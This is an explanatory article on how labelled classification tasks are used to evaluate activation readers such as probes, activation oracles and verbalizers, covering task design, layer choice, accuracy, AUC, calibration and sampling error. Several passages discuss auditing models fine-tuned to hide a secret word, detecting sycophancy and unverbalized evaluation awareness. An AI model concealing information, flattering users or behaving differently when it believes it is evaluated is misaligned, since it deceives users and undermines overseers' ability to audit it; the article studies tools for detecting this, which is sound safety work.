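# Classification tasks as tests of how readable a language model's activations are

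## Why old language tasks are used to test activations

A large language model is a program that takes in text and predicts what text is likely to come next. It splits its input into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and turns each token into a long list of numbers. In current models, these lists then pass through dozens of processing stages called layers. Each layer recomputes every token's list, drawing on the lists of the tokens before it, and the last layer produces a probability for each possible next token. An *activation* is the list that one layer computes for one token. It has a fixed length, often several thousand numbers, so researchers treat it as a vector.

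These vectors must carry whatever the model works out about a text on the way to its prediction, but nobody can see that information by looking at the numbers. Researchers have therefore built tools that turn an activation into an answer a person can check. Such a tool is an *activation reader*, and the model that supplies the activations is the *target model*. Much of the interest in these tools comes from safety work, because an activation may carry information that the model's output does not show. For example, in *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) tried to recover a secret word from models that give hints about the word but never state it.

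It is hard to know whether an activation reader works, because there is generally no answer key for what an activation encodes (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026, *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*). Researchers usually get around this by starting with texts that have a known property. For example, "They played soccer yesterday" is in the past tense. An experimenter can run that sentence through the target model, keep one activation, and test whether the reader can recover the tense from it without seeing the sentence. The same can be done for the names in a text, what it entails, whether it is true and whether its tone is positive. People had labelled large collections of sentences for most of these properties years before anyone trained a language model to answer questions about activations.

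### What a probe is

The simplest trained activation reader is a *probe*, a small classifier that researchers train on labelled activations to predict one property. A classifier is a function that takes in numbers and outputs a label. Training adjusts the function's internal settings so that its labels match the correct ones in a set of examples as closely as possible.

Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, sets this out more formally. A model $f$ maps an input $x$ to an output $\hat{y}$, having learned to do so from some original dataset $D_O$. Along the way it produces a representation of the input at each layer $l$, written $f_l(x)$. A probe $g$ is a separate function from that representation to a property $z$:

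$$g: f_l(x) \mapsto \hat{z}$$

The hat marks a prediction. In the soccer example, $x$ is the sentence, $f_l(x)$ is the activation and $z$ is the label "past". $y$ is reserved for the model's own task, which for a language model is predicting text. Researchers train $g$ on a probing dataset $D_P$ of inputs paired with their correct labels, without changing $f$. They then measure how well $g$ performs, usually by accuracy, on examples it was not trained on.

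Belinkov writes the resulting score as $\text{PERF}(g, f, D_O, D_P)$. The notation is clumsy, but it shows that a score, such as the 87.8% accuracy in Belinkov's example, depends on the probe and both datasets as well as the model.

Probes differ in how much computation they can do. A *linear probe* uses only weighted sums of the activation's entries. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a recent survey, describes one that multiplies the activation by a matrix of learned weights, adds a learned constant and converts the result into a label. A more flexible probe puts one or more nonlinear layers between the activation and the label, so it can detect properties that no weighted sum could.

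Existing labels suit this procedure because a probe needs many examples with known answers and somebody else has already paid for them. Where no labelled collection exists, software can often supply one for a simple property. Conneau, Kruszewski and colleagues (2018), in *What you can cram into a single \$&!#\*, vector*, built training sets of 100,000 sentences for each of ten tasks, and took many of the labels from an automatic parser. (The "known" answer is then only as good as the parser. When one of the team checked 200 sentences by hand for each of the five tasks that relied on it, the automatic labels were right 84% to 88% of the time.)

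A fixed set of questions also makes scores comparable. If the same kind of probe is trained at every layer of a model, the differences in accuracy show at which layer a property is easiest to read. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026) lists this as one of the main advantages of probing, and recommends using the results to shortlist parts of a model for closer study. Experimenters can also run the same sentences through two models, or through one model at two stages of training, and compare the scores.

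Researchers must choose in advance which property to test, and Belinkov notes that they tend to choose properties that existing annotated datasets cover, often only in English. Tense and sentiment became standard tests because labels were already available, though auditors have no pressing need to read a sentence's tense from an activation.

### From comparing encoders to comparing readers

Belinkov traces the method to 2015, when Köhn, and separately Gupta and colleagues, trained classifiers to predict grammatical and semantic properties from word embeddings, which are fixed vectors that each represent a single word. Researchers next applied the method to sentence encoders, networks that compress a sentence of any length into one vector. They had been ranking encoders by how well their vectors worked in a larger task, such as sentiment classification, but they could learn little from these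 rankings about what the vectors contained.

Adi, Kermany and colleagues (2016), in *Fine-grained Analysis of Sentence Embeddings Using Auxiliary Prediction Tasks*, replaced the large task with three very small ones: predicting how long a sentence is, whether a given word occurs in it, and which of two given words comes first. They trained classifiers on vectors from 150,000 Wikipedia sentences. For length, the classifiers had to choose one of eight bands. They were 82% to 87% accurate with vectors from a network that processes words in order, provided the vectors had enough dimensions. With a much cruder encoder, which averages the vectors of the words, they were 45% to 65% accurate. Always guessing the most common band would score about 20%.

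The averaging encoder discards word order, since an average is the same whatever order the words come in. Yet the classifier put two words in the right order 70% of the time, against 50% for guessing. Adi and colleagues suggest that some words tend to precede others in English, and that a classifier can learn this pattern. If so, the classifier beat chance without recovering the word order from the encoding.

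Conneau and colleagues expanded the programme to ten tasks, including predicting sentence length, identifying syntactic properties and detecting whether a noun or verb had been replaced with an implausible one. They applied these tasks to three encoder designs trained in a variety of ways. They also gave the clearest defence of easy tasks, which is that hard ones can be solved in unintended ways. In one well-known entailment dataset, for example, checking for negation words is enough to get good accuracy. Such shortcuts are less likely when the question is about the tense of the main verb, and experimenters can control for those that remain. If a classifier can learn to answer that question, they wrote, the encoder "is storing readable tense information". In 2018 it hardly mattered which classifier did the reading. The classifier was a measuring instrument, and according to Belinkov, the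 encoders ranked much the same when the team replaced a simpler classifier with a more complex one.

From 2024, researchers began testing the methods used to read activations. In *Patchscopes*, Ghandeharioun, Caciularu and colleagues (2024) objected that a probe needs training data and a fixed list of possible answers, and that it returns class probabilities when a researcher might want an explanation. Their alternative takes an activation from one run of a model and inserts it into a second run on a different prompt, such as "The capital of X is", in place of the X. The model's continuation is the readout. They still used labelled questions to test the method, comparing it with trained probes on twelve commonsense and factual tasks. Patchscopes clearly beat the probes on six tasks and did about as well on five others.

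Karvonen and colleagues went further by training an *activation oracle*, a language model that takes activations as input and answers questions about them in words. Anthropic, whose researchers took part in the work, hopes that oracles will act as probes "on demand", so that a researcher can write a question instead of training a new classifier for each property. Seven old classification tasks, including tense, named entities, entailment, truth and sentiment, are part of the oracle's training. Another seven, including the language of a text, the topic of a news story and whether a subject is singular or plural, are *held-out tasks*, which are left out of training entirely. A high score on language identification shows that the oracle can answer a kind of question it was not trained on. This is much closer to what an auditor would want from it than correctly labelling the tense of new sentences,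 which it was trained to do.

A *verbalizer* is a language model that writes a free-form description of an activation without being asked a particular question. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained verbalizers by rewarding descriptions from which a second model could rebuild the original vector. That reward does not measure classification, so they used classification as one of five outside checks, with a grader model judging whether the descriptions gave the right answer. For the verbalizer of Claude Opus 4.6, accuracy rose from 83% to 86% during training. They use the scores to compare verbalizers, especially at different points in a training run, because a language model given the whole text would probably do well on the same questions. *Universal Activation Verbalizer* (2026) also uses old sentiment and news-topic datasets for part of its evaluation.

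By late 2026, these tasks had become close to an acceptance test for new tools. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, a paper from October 2026, used the published recipe to train an activation oracle for one open model. The oracle scored 92.5% on language identification, 85.3% on news topics and 84.1% on singular and plural, all held-out tasks with a chance level of 50%. The paper took these scores to suggest that the oracle had "learned to read activations in general". They do show that it could read properties it was not trained on, but "in general" seems too strong for three classification tasks about plain features of a text, particularly as the oracle's job in the study was to interpret the *difference* between the activations of two models.

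Conneau and colleagues compared encoders ($f$ in Belinkov's notation), whereas the recent work compares readers ($g$), or successive versions of one reader, on the activations of a given target model. This change is easy to miss because the sentences, labels and accuracy formula can all stay the same. It matters most when a score is low. Adi and colleagues assumed that if no classifier can be trained to predict a property from a vector, the vector does not encode it, or not in a useful way. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues list several possible explanations for their modest three-point gain: the information may be missing from that activation, the evaluation may be noisy, or the information may be hard to put into words even for a perfect verbalizer. If an ordinary probe easily recovers the property from the same activations, the problem is probably in the new reader.

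### Present, decodable, expressible, used

If someone reports that a model's activation "contains" the past tense of "They played soccer yesterday," they could mean four different things.

Tense is *present* in an activation if, across many sentences, the vector varies systematically with tense, so that a perfect decoder could do better than guessing. The vector could still hold tense in a form so scrambled that every practical decoder would fail. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) makes the weaker point that a linear probe's failure does not show that the information is absent, and cites a nonlinear probe that recovered the syntactic structure of sentences more accurately than comparable linear ones.

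It could mean that tense is *decodable*, which always means decodable by a specified reader. For example, a linear probe trained on activations from the middle layer labels this sentence "past". The probe may be responding to the word "played" or the presence of "yesterday" rather than to tense itself. *Beyond Decodability* (2026) describes the same problem with parts of speech, where many words belong almost exclusively to one category, so a probe can infer the category by identifying the word. Researchers have devised controls for some of what a probe learns by itself.

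Or the claim could be that tense is *expressible*, meaning that an activation oracle answers "past" when asked, or a verbalizer mentions past events in its description. This can fail even when decoding succeeds. In *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, Bersia and Gaintseva (2026) trained oracles on the activations of models that hide a secret word, expecting the oracles to become specialists in reading those models. In the clearest case, an oracle trained on the unmodified model named the hidden word 94% of the time, while an oracle trained on the model hiding that word named it only 35% of the time. Linear probes could still find the word inside the second oracle, even though that oracle usually failed to name it.

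The opposite error is also possible. In Anthropic's example, a target model represents various facts about a user but has not inferred that the user is Irish. An oracle with enough knowledge of its own might infer this from those facts and report it as though it had found it in the activations. With the soccer sentence, an oracle might reconstruct the words from the activation and then work out the tense itself.

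Finally, the claim could be that the target model *uses* the tense, and evidence for this would have to come from changing the activation. If altering the part that carries the tense made the model continue with "and they win" instead of "and they won", the model was using it. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) found that image models that count objects can leave decodable information unused and can use information that is hard to decode. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) reports that many of the features a probe relies on can be disturbed without changing the model's behaviour.

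A classification score is direct evidence about decodability when the reader is a probe, and about expressibility when the reader is an oracle or a verbalizer. It can also be indirect evidence of presence. If the reader does better than it could have done without the activation, the activation must carry information that correlates with tense. A poor score does not show that this information is absent. Even a high score does not show that the model uses the property, because the experimenter read the activation without changing it.

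## From a labelled sentence to a score

Karvonen and colleagues built the best-known collection of these tests for their activation oracles in December 2025. It turns existing labelled datasets, such as film reviews, into yes/no questions about activations.

The fragment "contains no wit, only labored gags" is labelled "negative" in SST-2, a dataset of film-review sentences with labels for tone. A probe could train on that label directly, but an oracle needs a question. Karvonen and colleagues had a language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, write about 20 paraphrased question templates for each task, each with a gap for a label. Filling the gap with the true label gives a question such as "Is this a negative review?", and the correct answer is yes. If every question used the true label, an oracle could get full marks by always answering yes. So for a random half of the texts, they insert a wrong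 label, which would turn this item into a question about whether the review is positive. When there are several wrong labels, as with languages, they pick one at random. Two of the datasets already contain both true and false cases and don't need this step.

The substitution balances yes and no answers across a task as a whole, but not necessarily for each label. Suppose that 40% of the texts in a ten-label task share one label, and that each text's wrong label is drawn evenly from the nine that don't apply to it. Questions naming the common label would then have the answer yes about 86% of the time, and an oracle could learn this without reading any activation.

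The target model reads the review and nothing else. Only the oracle gets the question, so the item tests whether the target model registers the tone of a review when nobody has asked about it. The experimenter keeps the activation $v$ from one layer and one token. The oracle's prompt consists of the layer number, a placeholder token and the question. Once the oracle has processed this prompt through its second layer, the software adds the activation to the oracle's own vector $h$ at the placeholder:

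$$h' = h + \lVert h \rVert \frac{v}{\lVert v \rVert}$$

The double bars stand for the length of a vector. The formula keeps the direction of $v$ and rescales it to the length of $h$, so it loses anything the target model encodes only in the length of its activation. (In an earlier version, the software overwrote $h$ instead of adding to it, and the vectors at the placeholder grew 100,000-fold during training.) The oracle answers "Yes", which matches the stored answer, so the item counts as correct.

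A verbalizer needs one more step, because its description may not mention the tone. In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) gave each description to a second language model, along with the question and the possible answers but not the source text. This judge has to choose an answer, so it guesses if the description doesn't address the question.

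SST-2 is one of fourteen datasets in the collection.

| Dataset | Use | What the question asks |
|---|---|---|
| Geometry of Truth | Training | Is this statement true? |
| Relations | Training | Does the stated relation between two things hold? |
| SST-2 | Training | Is this film review positive (or negative)? |
| MD Gender | Training | Is this text about a man (or a woman)? |
| SNLI | Training | Is a second sentence consistent with this one? |
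| NER | Training | Does this text mention a given name? |
| Tense | Training | Is this sentence in a given tense? |
| Language Identification | Held out | Is this text in a given language? |
| AG News | Held out | Is this story about a given topic? |
| Singular/Plural | Held out | Is the subject one individual? |
| Headline: Trump | Held out | Is this headline about Donald Trump? |
| Headline: Obama | Held out | Is this headline about Barack Obama? |
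| Headline: China | Held out | Is this headline about China? |
| Historical Figure Is Male | Held out | Is this person male? |

Each training dataset supplies 48,000 sequences, and the total of 336,000 makes up about a third of the oracle's training. The rest is 600,000 exercises in predicting the words before or after an activation, and 64,000 questions about the instructions given to a chatbot. Each held-out dataset supplies 250 texts, and the oracle answers three randomly chosen questions about each, for a total of 750 answers per task.

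An oracle that does well on the film review has learned that task from 48,000 training examples. The same is true of the tense, named entity, entailment and truth tasks.

### What "held out" can mean

In the weakest sense, only the example is new. The oracle was not trained on this review, but it was trained on thousands of questions about the tone of other reviews. This is the usual standard for a probe.

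The seven held-out datasets are new tasks, but some closely resemble training tasks. "Historical Figure Is Male" gives the oracle an activation from a name such as "Margaret of Clisson" and asks whether the person is male. The texts differ from those in MD Gender, but the question is nearly the same as one from training. The three headline tasks are also close to a training task that asks whether a text mentions a given name. The tasks on language identification, news topics and singular or plural subjects don't closely resemble any training task, so they are better evidence that an oracle can handle an unfamiliar question.

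Researchers can also hold out layers. Karvonen and colleagues trained the oracle on activations from 25%, 50% and 75% of the way through the target model, then tested it on layers in between.

Auditors will probably care more about whether the target model is new. They often need to examine a fine-tuned model, one whose weights were changed by further training, and training a new reader for each one would be expensive. Karvonen and colleagues' oracles weren't trained on activations from fine-tuned models, yet they recovered some of the facts and secrets that fine-tuning had put into one. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* found that verbalizers reconstruct the activations of lightly fine-tuned copies almost as well as those of the original. But good reconstruction doesn't guarantee that a description contains the fact an auditor wants. *Selecting The Most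 Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) applied verbalizers unchanged to twelve models fine-tuned to hint at a secret word, and the descriptions named the word at only 14% to 27% of token positions.

Finally, a reader's training may not reward the task at all. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues reward their verbalizers for reconstruction rather than classification, so tense and sentiment are unseen tests. Lek and colleagues use twelve tasks as unseen tests, including tense, entity names, entailment and sentiment, with 112 examples of each.

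Even here the separation isn't complete. Before the rewards begin, a verbalizer learns to imitate summaries of texts written by another language model. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' instructions for these summaries suggest mentioning style, genre and grammatical structure. A summary of the film review would very likely mention that the review is hostile, so the verbalizer may have had some indirect practice at describing sentiment.

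If an oracle and a verbalizer both score 85% on tense, the oracle has applied a trained skill to new sentences, while the verbalizer has produced the tense without being asked for it, or at least enough information for a judge to infer it. A fair comparison would need tasks that neither was trained on.

### Choosing the token and the layer

An activation reflects only the text up to its own token, so the choice of token determines how much of the review the target model has processed. In two thirds of the classification training examples, the oracle gets a single activation from a random position one to five tokens before the end. In the film review, the position five tokens before the end is at about the word "wit", so an activation from there doesn't reflect the words "labored gags".

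Karvonen and colleagues chose random positions because always reading the same one, such as the last token, made the oracle generalise badly. Their held-out tests nevertheless all use one position, just before the marker that ends the text. The resulting scores don't show how well the oracle copes with other positions. (They built the oracle for Claude Haiku 3.5 differently. Its single-activation training used only the final token, and all its activations came from one middle layer.)

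In the remaining third of the examples, the oracle gets up to 50 consecutive activations. Karvonen and colleagues kept this share small because an oracle given a whole sentence's activations can often solve the task by text inversion, which means reconstructing the sentence and answering from that. Giving the oracle a single activation limits text inversion but may not prevent it for a text as short as the film review.

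Giving the oracle only one token's activation works less well when the relevant information is spread over many tokens. In *Building Better Activation Oracles*, Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) asked an oracle why a model was about to abandon a line of reasoning. Its answers averaged 1.26 out of 5 for correctness when it was given only the last activation, and 2.10 when it was given the last 50. A single-token test therefore suits properties that the model has encoded in one activation by the end of a sentence, but it may badly understate how well an oracle can identify other properties.

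Classification scores were surprisingly similar at 25%, 50% and 75% of the way through the model. They stayed high at 33% and 66%, depths the oracle was not trained on, but fell substantially at 0% and 10%. The earliest layers may hold less of the relevant information, or the oracle may not work well on activations so different from its training data. Training a probe on the 10% layer could separate these explanations, because a successful probe would show that the information is there.

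On harder tasks, accuracy depends much more on which layer the activations come from. Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026), in *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles*, tested oracles on models that hide a secret word. On Qwen3.6-27B, the oracle was right 41% of the time with activations from 75% depth, but only 6% of the time at 50%. Gemma-2-9B showed roughly the reverse pattern, with the word readable between about 25% and 50% depth and accuracy declining after that. Bauer and colleagues got their best single-layer results on a mixed benchmark at 62% depth, and slightly better ones by supplying five neighbouring layers together.

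If classification scores on Qwen3.6-27B vary as little between layers as they did on the models that Karvonen and colleagues tested, they would not help an auditor choose between these layers. An auditor who chose the middle layer would miss most of the secret words the oracle could have found.

### Accuracy and the habit of answering "No"

Accuracy is the share of answers that match the stored ones. How impressive it is depends on the number of possible answers. Karvonen and colleagues' questions have two, so guessing gives 50%, whereas the tasks of Lek and colleagues have anywhere from two to 14. A *chance-adjusted score* puts them on the same scale:

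$$\text{chance-adjusted score} = \frac{\text{accuracy} - \text{chance}}{1 - \text{chance}}$$

On this scale, guessing scores 0 and perfect accuracy scores 1. An accuracy of 85% becomes 0.70 on a yes/no task and about 0.84 on a task with 14 equally likely answers. Bauer and colleagues use such scores for AObench, their benchmark of eleven varied tasks. Their changes to the training recipe nearly doubled the average score, from 0.244 to 0.435, which on a yes/no task would be a rise in accuracy from 62% to 72%.

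How missing answers are counted also affects accuracy. Lek and colleagues average only over the cases in which both the verbalizer and the judge produced usable output. Torrielli and colleagues count an empty answer as wrong, which noticeably lowers the accuracy of one of their oracles because 14% of its answers are empty.

A more serious problem is that accuracy can't distinguish an oracle with no information from one with a strong preference for one answer. Bauer and colleagues found that oracles based on Qwen models often answer "No" whatever the question. On one of their tasks, detecting sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), Karvonen and colleagues' original oracle had an accuracy of 0.50, the same as guessing, but a *ROC AUC* of 0.83.

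A language model chooses its next word by giving every word in its vocabulary a number called a logit. Subtracting the logit for "No" from the logit for "Yes" gives a margin, and an oracle limited to those two words outputs "Yes" when the margin is above zero. ROC AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that a randomly chosen item whose correct answer is yes has a higher margin than a randomly chosen item whose correct answer is no. It does not depend on the threshold of zero. Random ordering gives 0.5 and perfect ordering gives 1.

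Suppose that three "yes" items have margins of −1, −2 and −4, and three "no" items have margins of −3, −5 and −6. Every margin is negative, so the oracle answers "No" to all six and gets three right. But the "yes" item has the higher margin in eight of the nine possible pairs of a "yes" item and a "no" item, so the AUC is 0.89. Moving the dividing line from 0 to −2.5 would raise accuracy from 50% to 83%.

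AUC is the better measure of what an oracle can read, and the AUC of 0.83 shows that this one was getting useful information about sycophancy. But a user who asks the oracle one question still gets the reply "No", so accuracy is the better measure of what the user will learn. Using the hidden information requires access to the logits, and usually some labelled examples to set the threshold.

Bauer and colleagues recommend AUC partly because it is less sensitive to how a question is phrased. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues reworded questions to their own oracles, the scores shifted by about 10% in either direction. Karvonen and colleagues use several paraphrases of each question, which averages over some of this variation but also hides it.

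Experimenters can cancel some biases without labels. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) describes asking an oracle whether a model believes it is "in evaluation or in deployment", then repeating the question with the two options reversed. Averaging the logit differences removes any preference for whichever option comes last, but not a preference for the word "deployment" itself.

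### Confidence in a single answer

A score is an average over many items, but someone using an oracle in practice has a single answer and needs to know how far to trust it. Torrielli and colleagues compared five ways of assigning confidence to an answer on four oracles, with 6,000 answers for each combination. The oracles had to name the secret word, always one of the same 20.

Confidence is *calibrated* if answers given with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. To measure this, Torrielli and colleagues sort the answers into ten bands by confidence. In each band they take the gap between the average confidence and the share of correct answers, and then average the gaps, giving more weight to bands with more answers. The result is the expected calibration error, and lower is better. An oracle that is right 40% of the time could get a perfect result by reporting 40% confidence in everything,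 which would be useless for telling good answers from bad ones. So they also report an AUC, here the probability that a correct answer gets a higher confidence than an incorrect one. (The AUC of 0.83 for sycophancy compared "yes" items with "no" items, so the two figures are not comparable.)

The table gives the range across the four oracles.

| Source of the confidence | Accuracy | Calibration error | AUC |
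|---|---|---|---|
| A number from 0 to 100 that the oracle writes | 22–43% | 0.56–0.78 | 0.40–0.53 |
| The probability of the answer word | 22–43% | 0.04–0.26 | 0.67–0.91 |
| Agreement among 20 sampled answers | 22–43% | 0.06–0.18 | 0.72–0.89 |
| The probability of the label "very high", out of five confidence labels | 22–43% | 0.07–0.43 | 0.64–0.81 |
| Forced choice among the 20 candidate words | 53–65% | 0.08–0.13 | 0.92–0.96 |

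The written number is not a useful guide to whether an oracle's answer is correct. The Gemma-2-9B oracle wrote "100" almost every time, and the Qwen3.6-27B oracle wrote higher numbers, on average, when it was wrong than when it was right.

Forced choice gave the highest accuracy and AUC for every oracle. On Gemma-2-9B it raised accuracy from 22% to 59%. In almost all the wrong free-text answers, the oracles named none of the 20 words and instead wrote something like "secret" or "password", or nothing at all. Forced choice still picked out the right word in a third to a half of these cases.

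A yes/no classification question is also a forced choice. "Is this a negative review?" supplies both the property (sentiment) and a candidate value (negative), so the oracle only has to accept or reject that value. An auditor looking for an unknown problem has no list of candidates, and should expect worse results than the classification scores suggest.

Checking whether repeated answers agree doesn't require a list. Bauer and colleagues asked an oracle for the secret word ten times and kept an answer only if at least eight of the ten agreed. The kept answers were right 94.3% of the time, compared with 46.6% for unfiltered answers, but only 19.4% of the items had an answer left. This may suit an auditor who can collect activations from many prompts, but it would be hard to accept with only one conversation to examine.

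### Sampling error

Even a perfectly designed test would give a slightly different score with different texts. If a reader has accuracy $p$ on $n$ independent items, the usual 95% interval extends on either side of the score by about

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

For 85% accuracy on 250 texts, the margin of error is 4.4 percentage points, giving an interval of about 80.6% to 89.4%. On the chance-adjusted scale, the score would be 0.70, with a margin of about 0.09. With 112 texts, as Lek and colleagues use for each task, the margin for the same accuracy is 6.6 percentage points.

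Karvonen and colleagues collect 750 answers per task by asking three questions about each of 250 activations. If the activation from a particular review is hard to read, the oracle will probably get all three questions about it wrong, and the second and third failures add little information. The margin would shrink to 2.6 points with $n = 750$, but only if all the answers were independent. If the three results always matched, the 750 answers would give as much information as 250 independent ones, and the margin would be 4.4 points. With a correlation of 0.5 between them, they would give as much as 375, for a margin of 3.6 points. Without knowing the correlation, it is safest to use the 4.4-point margin.

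Experimenters who have the individual results don't have to guess the correlation. They can draw 250 texts at random from the test set, allowing repeats and keeping each text's three answers together, and recompute the score. Repeating this a thousand times gives a spread of scores, which determines the interval. Torrielli and colleagues needed this kind of correction more than most, because their 6,000 answers per method cover only 20 secret words, and all 300 answers for a word come from the same fine-tuned model. They resampled whole words and found that the ranking of the methods almost never changed.

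Averaging over tasks gives a narrower interval. If an oracle scored 85% on all seven held-out tasks, the margin for the average would be about 1.7 points, based on 1,750 texts. This margin covers the uncertainty from drawing new texts for the same seven tasks, but not the uncertainty about how the oracle would do on an eighth. Three of the seven tasks are about what a headline mentions, so the average is weighted heavily towards one kind of question. The margin also leaves out chance variation in training. Bauer and colleagues trained several of their oracles three times with different random seeds and based their intervals on the variation between runs, which is more relevant to a claim that one training recipe beats another.

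When two readers answer the same items, comparing their separate intervals wastes information. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *On the data requirements of probing*, use McNemar's test, which looks only at the items on which the readers differ. Let $b$ be the number that only the first reader gets right and $c$ the number that only the second gets right. The test statistic is

$$\chi^2 = \frac{(b-c)^2}{b+c}$$

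and a value above 3.84 is significant at the usual 5% level. Suppose one reader beats another by four points on 250 texts, or ten texts. If it alone is right on 12 and the other alone on 2, the statistic is 7.1, which is good evidence of a real difference. If the numbers are 30 and 20, the lead is still ten texts but the statistic is only 2.0, and the lead could easily be luck. (With three questions per text, the experimenter would first have to reduce them to one result, for instance by taking the majority.)

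Zhu and colleagues also estimate a test's power, the probability of detecting a real difference, by repeatedly drawing samples from the test data and counting how often the result is significant. They aim for a power of at least 0.8. They add that when a pilot study finds a gap of only about half a point, there may be no real difference between the readers for more texts to reveal.

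## What probes, oracles and written descriptions score

When a probe and a verbalizer read the same activations, the probe is usually more accurate. On one task, it beat a verbalizer by 49 percentage points. Because the activations are the same, the gap comes from how each method learns and how much information about the question it has in advance.

### Three kinds of probe

The most common probe is logistic regression, a linear probe whose output is a probability. For a probe that detects the past tense, the probability for an activation $v$ is

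$$p(v) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot v + b)}}$$

where $w$ holds one weight for each entry of the activation and $b$ is a constant. Training looks for the values that minimise

$$-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big[y_i \log p(v_i) + (1-y_i)\log(1-p(v_i))\big] + \lambda \lVert w \rVert^2$$

over $n$ labelled sentences, where $y_i$ is 1 for a past-tense sentence and 0 for any other. The first part grows when the probe gives the correct label a low probability. The last term penalises large weights, with a strength $\lambda$ that the experimenter chooses. Without it, a probe with several thousand weights could fit a few hundred sentences perfectly even if someone had labelled them at random.

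A simpler probe needs no such search. The experimenter averages the activations of the past-tense sentences, averages those of the other sentences, and uses the difference as the weights:

$$w = \mu_{\text{past}} - \mu_{\text{other}}$$

A difference-of-means probe puts the dividing line halfway between the two averages. It works with very few examples, but it doesn't account for how much each entry varies for other reasons. Suppose one entry is 1 higher on average in past-tense sentences, with a standard deviation of 0.1, while a second is 2 higher, with a standard deviation of 10. The probe gives the second entry twice the weight of the first, so if the noise is normally distributed and independent, it is right only about 55% of the time. Logistic regression would learn to rely on the first entry and make almost no mistakes.

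The third kind of probe first translates the activation into a different set of numbers. A *sparse autoencoder* is a network that approximates each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary:

$$v \approx c + \sum_i z_i d_i$$

Here $c$ is a constant vector, the $d_i$ are the dictionary's directions, and each feature $z_i$ is the amount of $d_i$ in the activation. The network learns the dictionary by reproducing many activations while keeping most features at zero. Researchers hope that each feature will correspond to one recognisable concept, such as "past events". If so, a probe could use a handful of features instead of the activation's thousands of entries, and might need fewer labelled examples.

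In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested classifiers built on sparse autoencoder features on 113 yes/no datasets, using activations from the last token of each text. They picked the features whose averages differed most between the two classes in the training data, usually the top 16 or 128, and trained a logistic regression on only those features. They compared it with ordinary logistic regression and four other standard classifiers that used the activations directly.

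With this many methods, one will often score highest by luck. Kantamneni and colleagues therefore simulated a researcher who picks a method for each dataset using separate validation data and only then looks at the test score. They tested whether adding sparse probes to the options would improve the researcher's results. With up to 1,024 training examples, the researcher would have picked a sparse probe for 14 of the 113 datasets, and the average test score would have been slightly lower than without sparse probes.

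Sparse probes didn't help when there were fewer examples, one class was rare, or some training labels were wrong. They often did worse than logistic regression when the test texts differed from the training texts. For example, one feature detected the phrase "living room" with an AUC of 0.99 in English prompts but only 0.64 in French translations, because it responded to the English words rather than to the idea of a living room.

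An earlier study had found a small advantage for sparse probes, but it used a single dataset and a weaker baseline. Kantamneni and colleagues failed to replicate the result: their sparse probes, reading only the last token, beat ordinary probes 2.2% of the time. They then showed on 60 of the datasets that a weak baseline can make sparse probes look better than they are. When sparse probes could use every token and ordinary probes only the last one, the sparse probes won 19.6% of the time. This fell to 8.7% once the ordinary probes could also use every token. A comparison between methods of reading activations can therefore easily reflect how much effort went into each method, and this also applies when probes are compared with language models.

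### How oracles do on tasks they were not trained on

An activation oracle usually starts as a copy of the target model. Training keeps the copied weights fixed and adjusts a much smaller set of added weights. For Qwen3-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, this took Karvonen and colleagues about 10 hours on one high-end chip. Their formula for adding activations to the oracle rescales each one, so activations from different layers arrive at a similar strength. The best layer for adding them seems to depend on the model. For the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3, adding the activation after the second layer instead of the first improved results on three secret-keeping tests by 1% to 11%. For the two smaller open models, the choice made no significant difference to the training loss.

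Karvonen and colleagues compared the full oracle with two other versions on the seven held-out classification tasks. The original model, with no oracle training, scored close to chance on every task. A version trained only on questions about system prompts, the standing instructions that a developer gives a chatbot, also did worse than the full oracle.

Karvonen and colleagues suspect that the untrained model failed because the prompt format was unfamiliar, not because it couldn't use the activation. The oracle trained on system prompts had never practised classification, so its lower score is unsurprising. The full oracle's lead over both therefore reflects better reading of activations as well as more practice at answering yes/no questions.

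A further experiment on Qwen3-8B partly separates the two. Karvonen and colleagues kept the training set at 400,000 examples but used 60% of it for predicting the words around an activation, which left far fewer yes/no questions. The resulting oracle did better on most of their tests, so practice with the question format can't be the whole explanation.

*Reading Between the Layers* gives figures for two of the released oracles on the held-out tasks. It compares them with new oracles that receive activations from several layers at once, using the same seven tasks and the same 750 questions per task. The average scores for the single-layer oracles can be calculated from the improvements it reports.

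| Target model | Layers read together | Average accuracy | Chance-adjusted score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 1 | 65.0% | 0.30 |
| Qwen3-4B | 3 | 71.6–72.2% | 0.43–0.44 |
| Qwen3-4B | 6 | 73.7–76.4% | 0.47–0.53 |
| Qwen3-8B | 1 | 69.8% | 0.40 |
| Qwen3-8B | 3 | 75.6–77.5% | 0.51–0.55 |

The ranges cover different amounts of training data. An average of 65% is well above chance but too low to make a single answer very useful. The single-layer oracle for Qwen3-4B was right only about 60% of the time on language identification and on singular versus plural subjects, and reading six layers raised both scores to between 80% and 90%. Yet the oracle in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, which followed the published single-layer recipe, scored 92.5% on language identification. An oracle's score on a task depends heavily on the target model and the training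 run.

Small edits to the text or the question could also change the answers. Removing the full stop from the end of one text changed an oracle's answer about the text's language, and starting a question with "Hi" changed another answer from "Yes" to "No".

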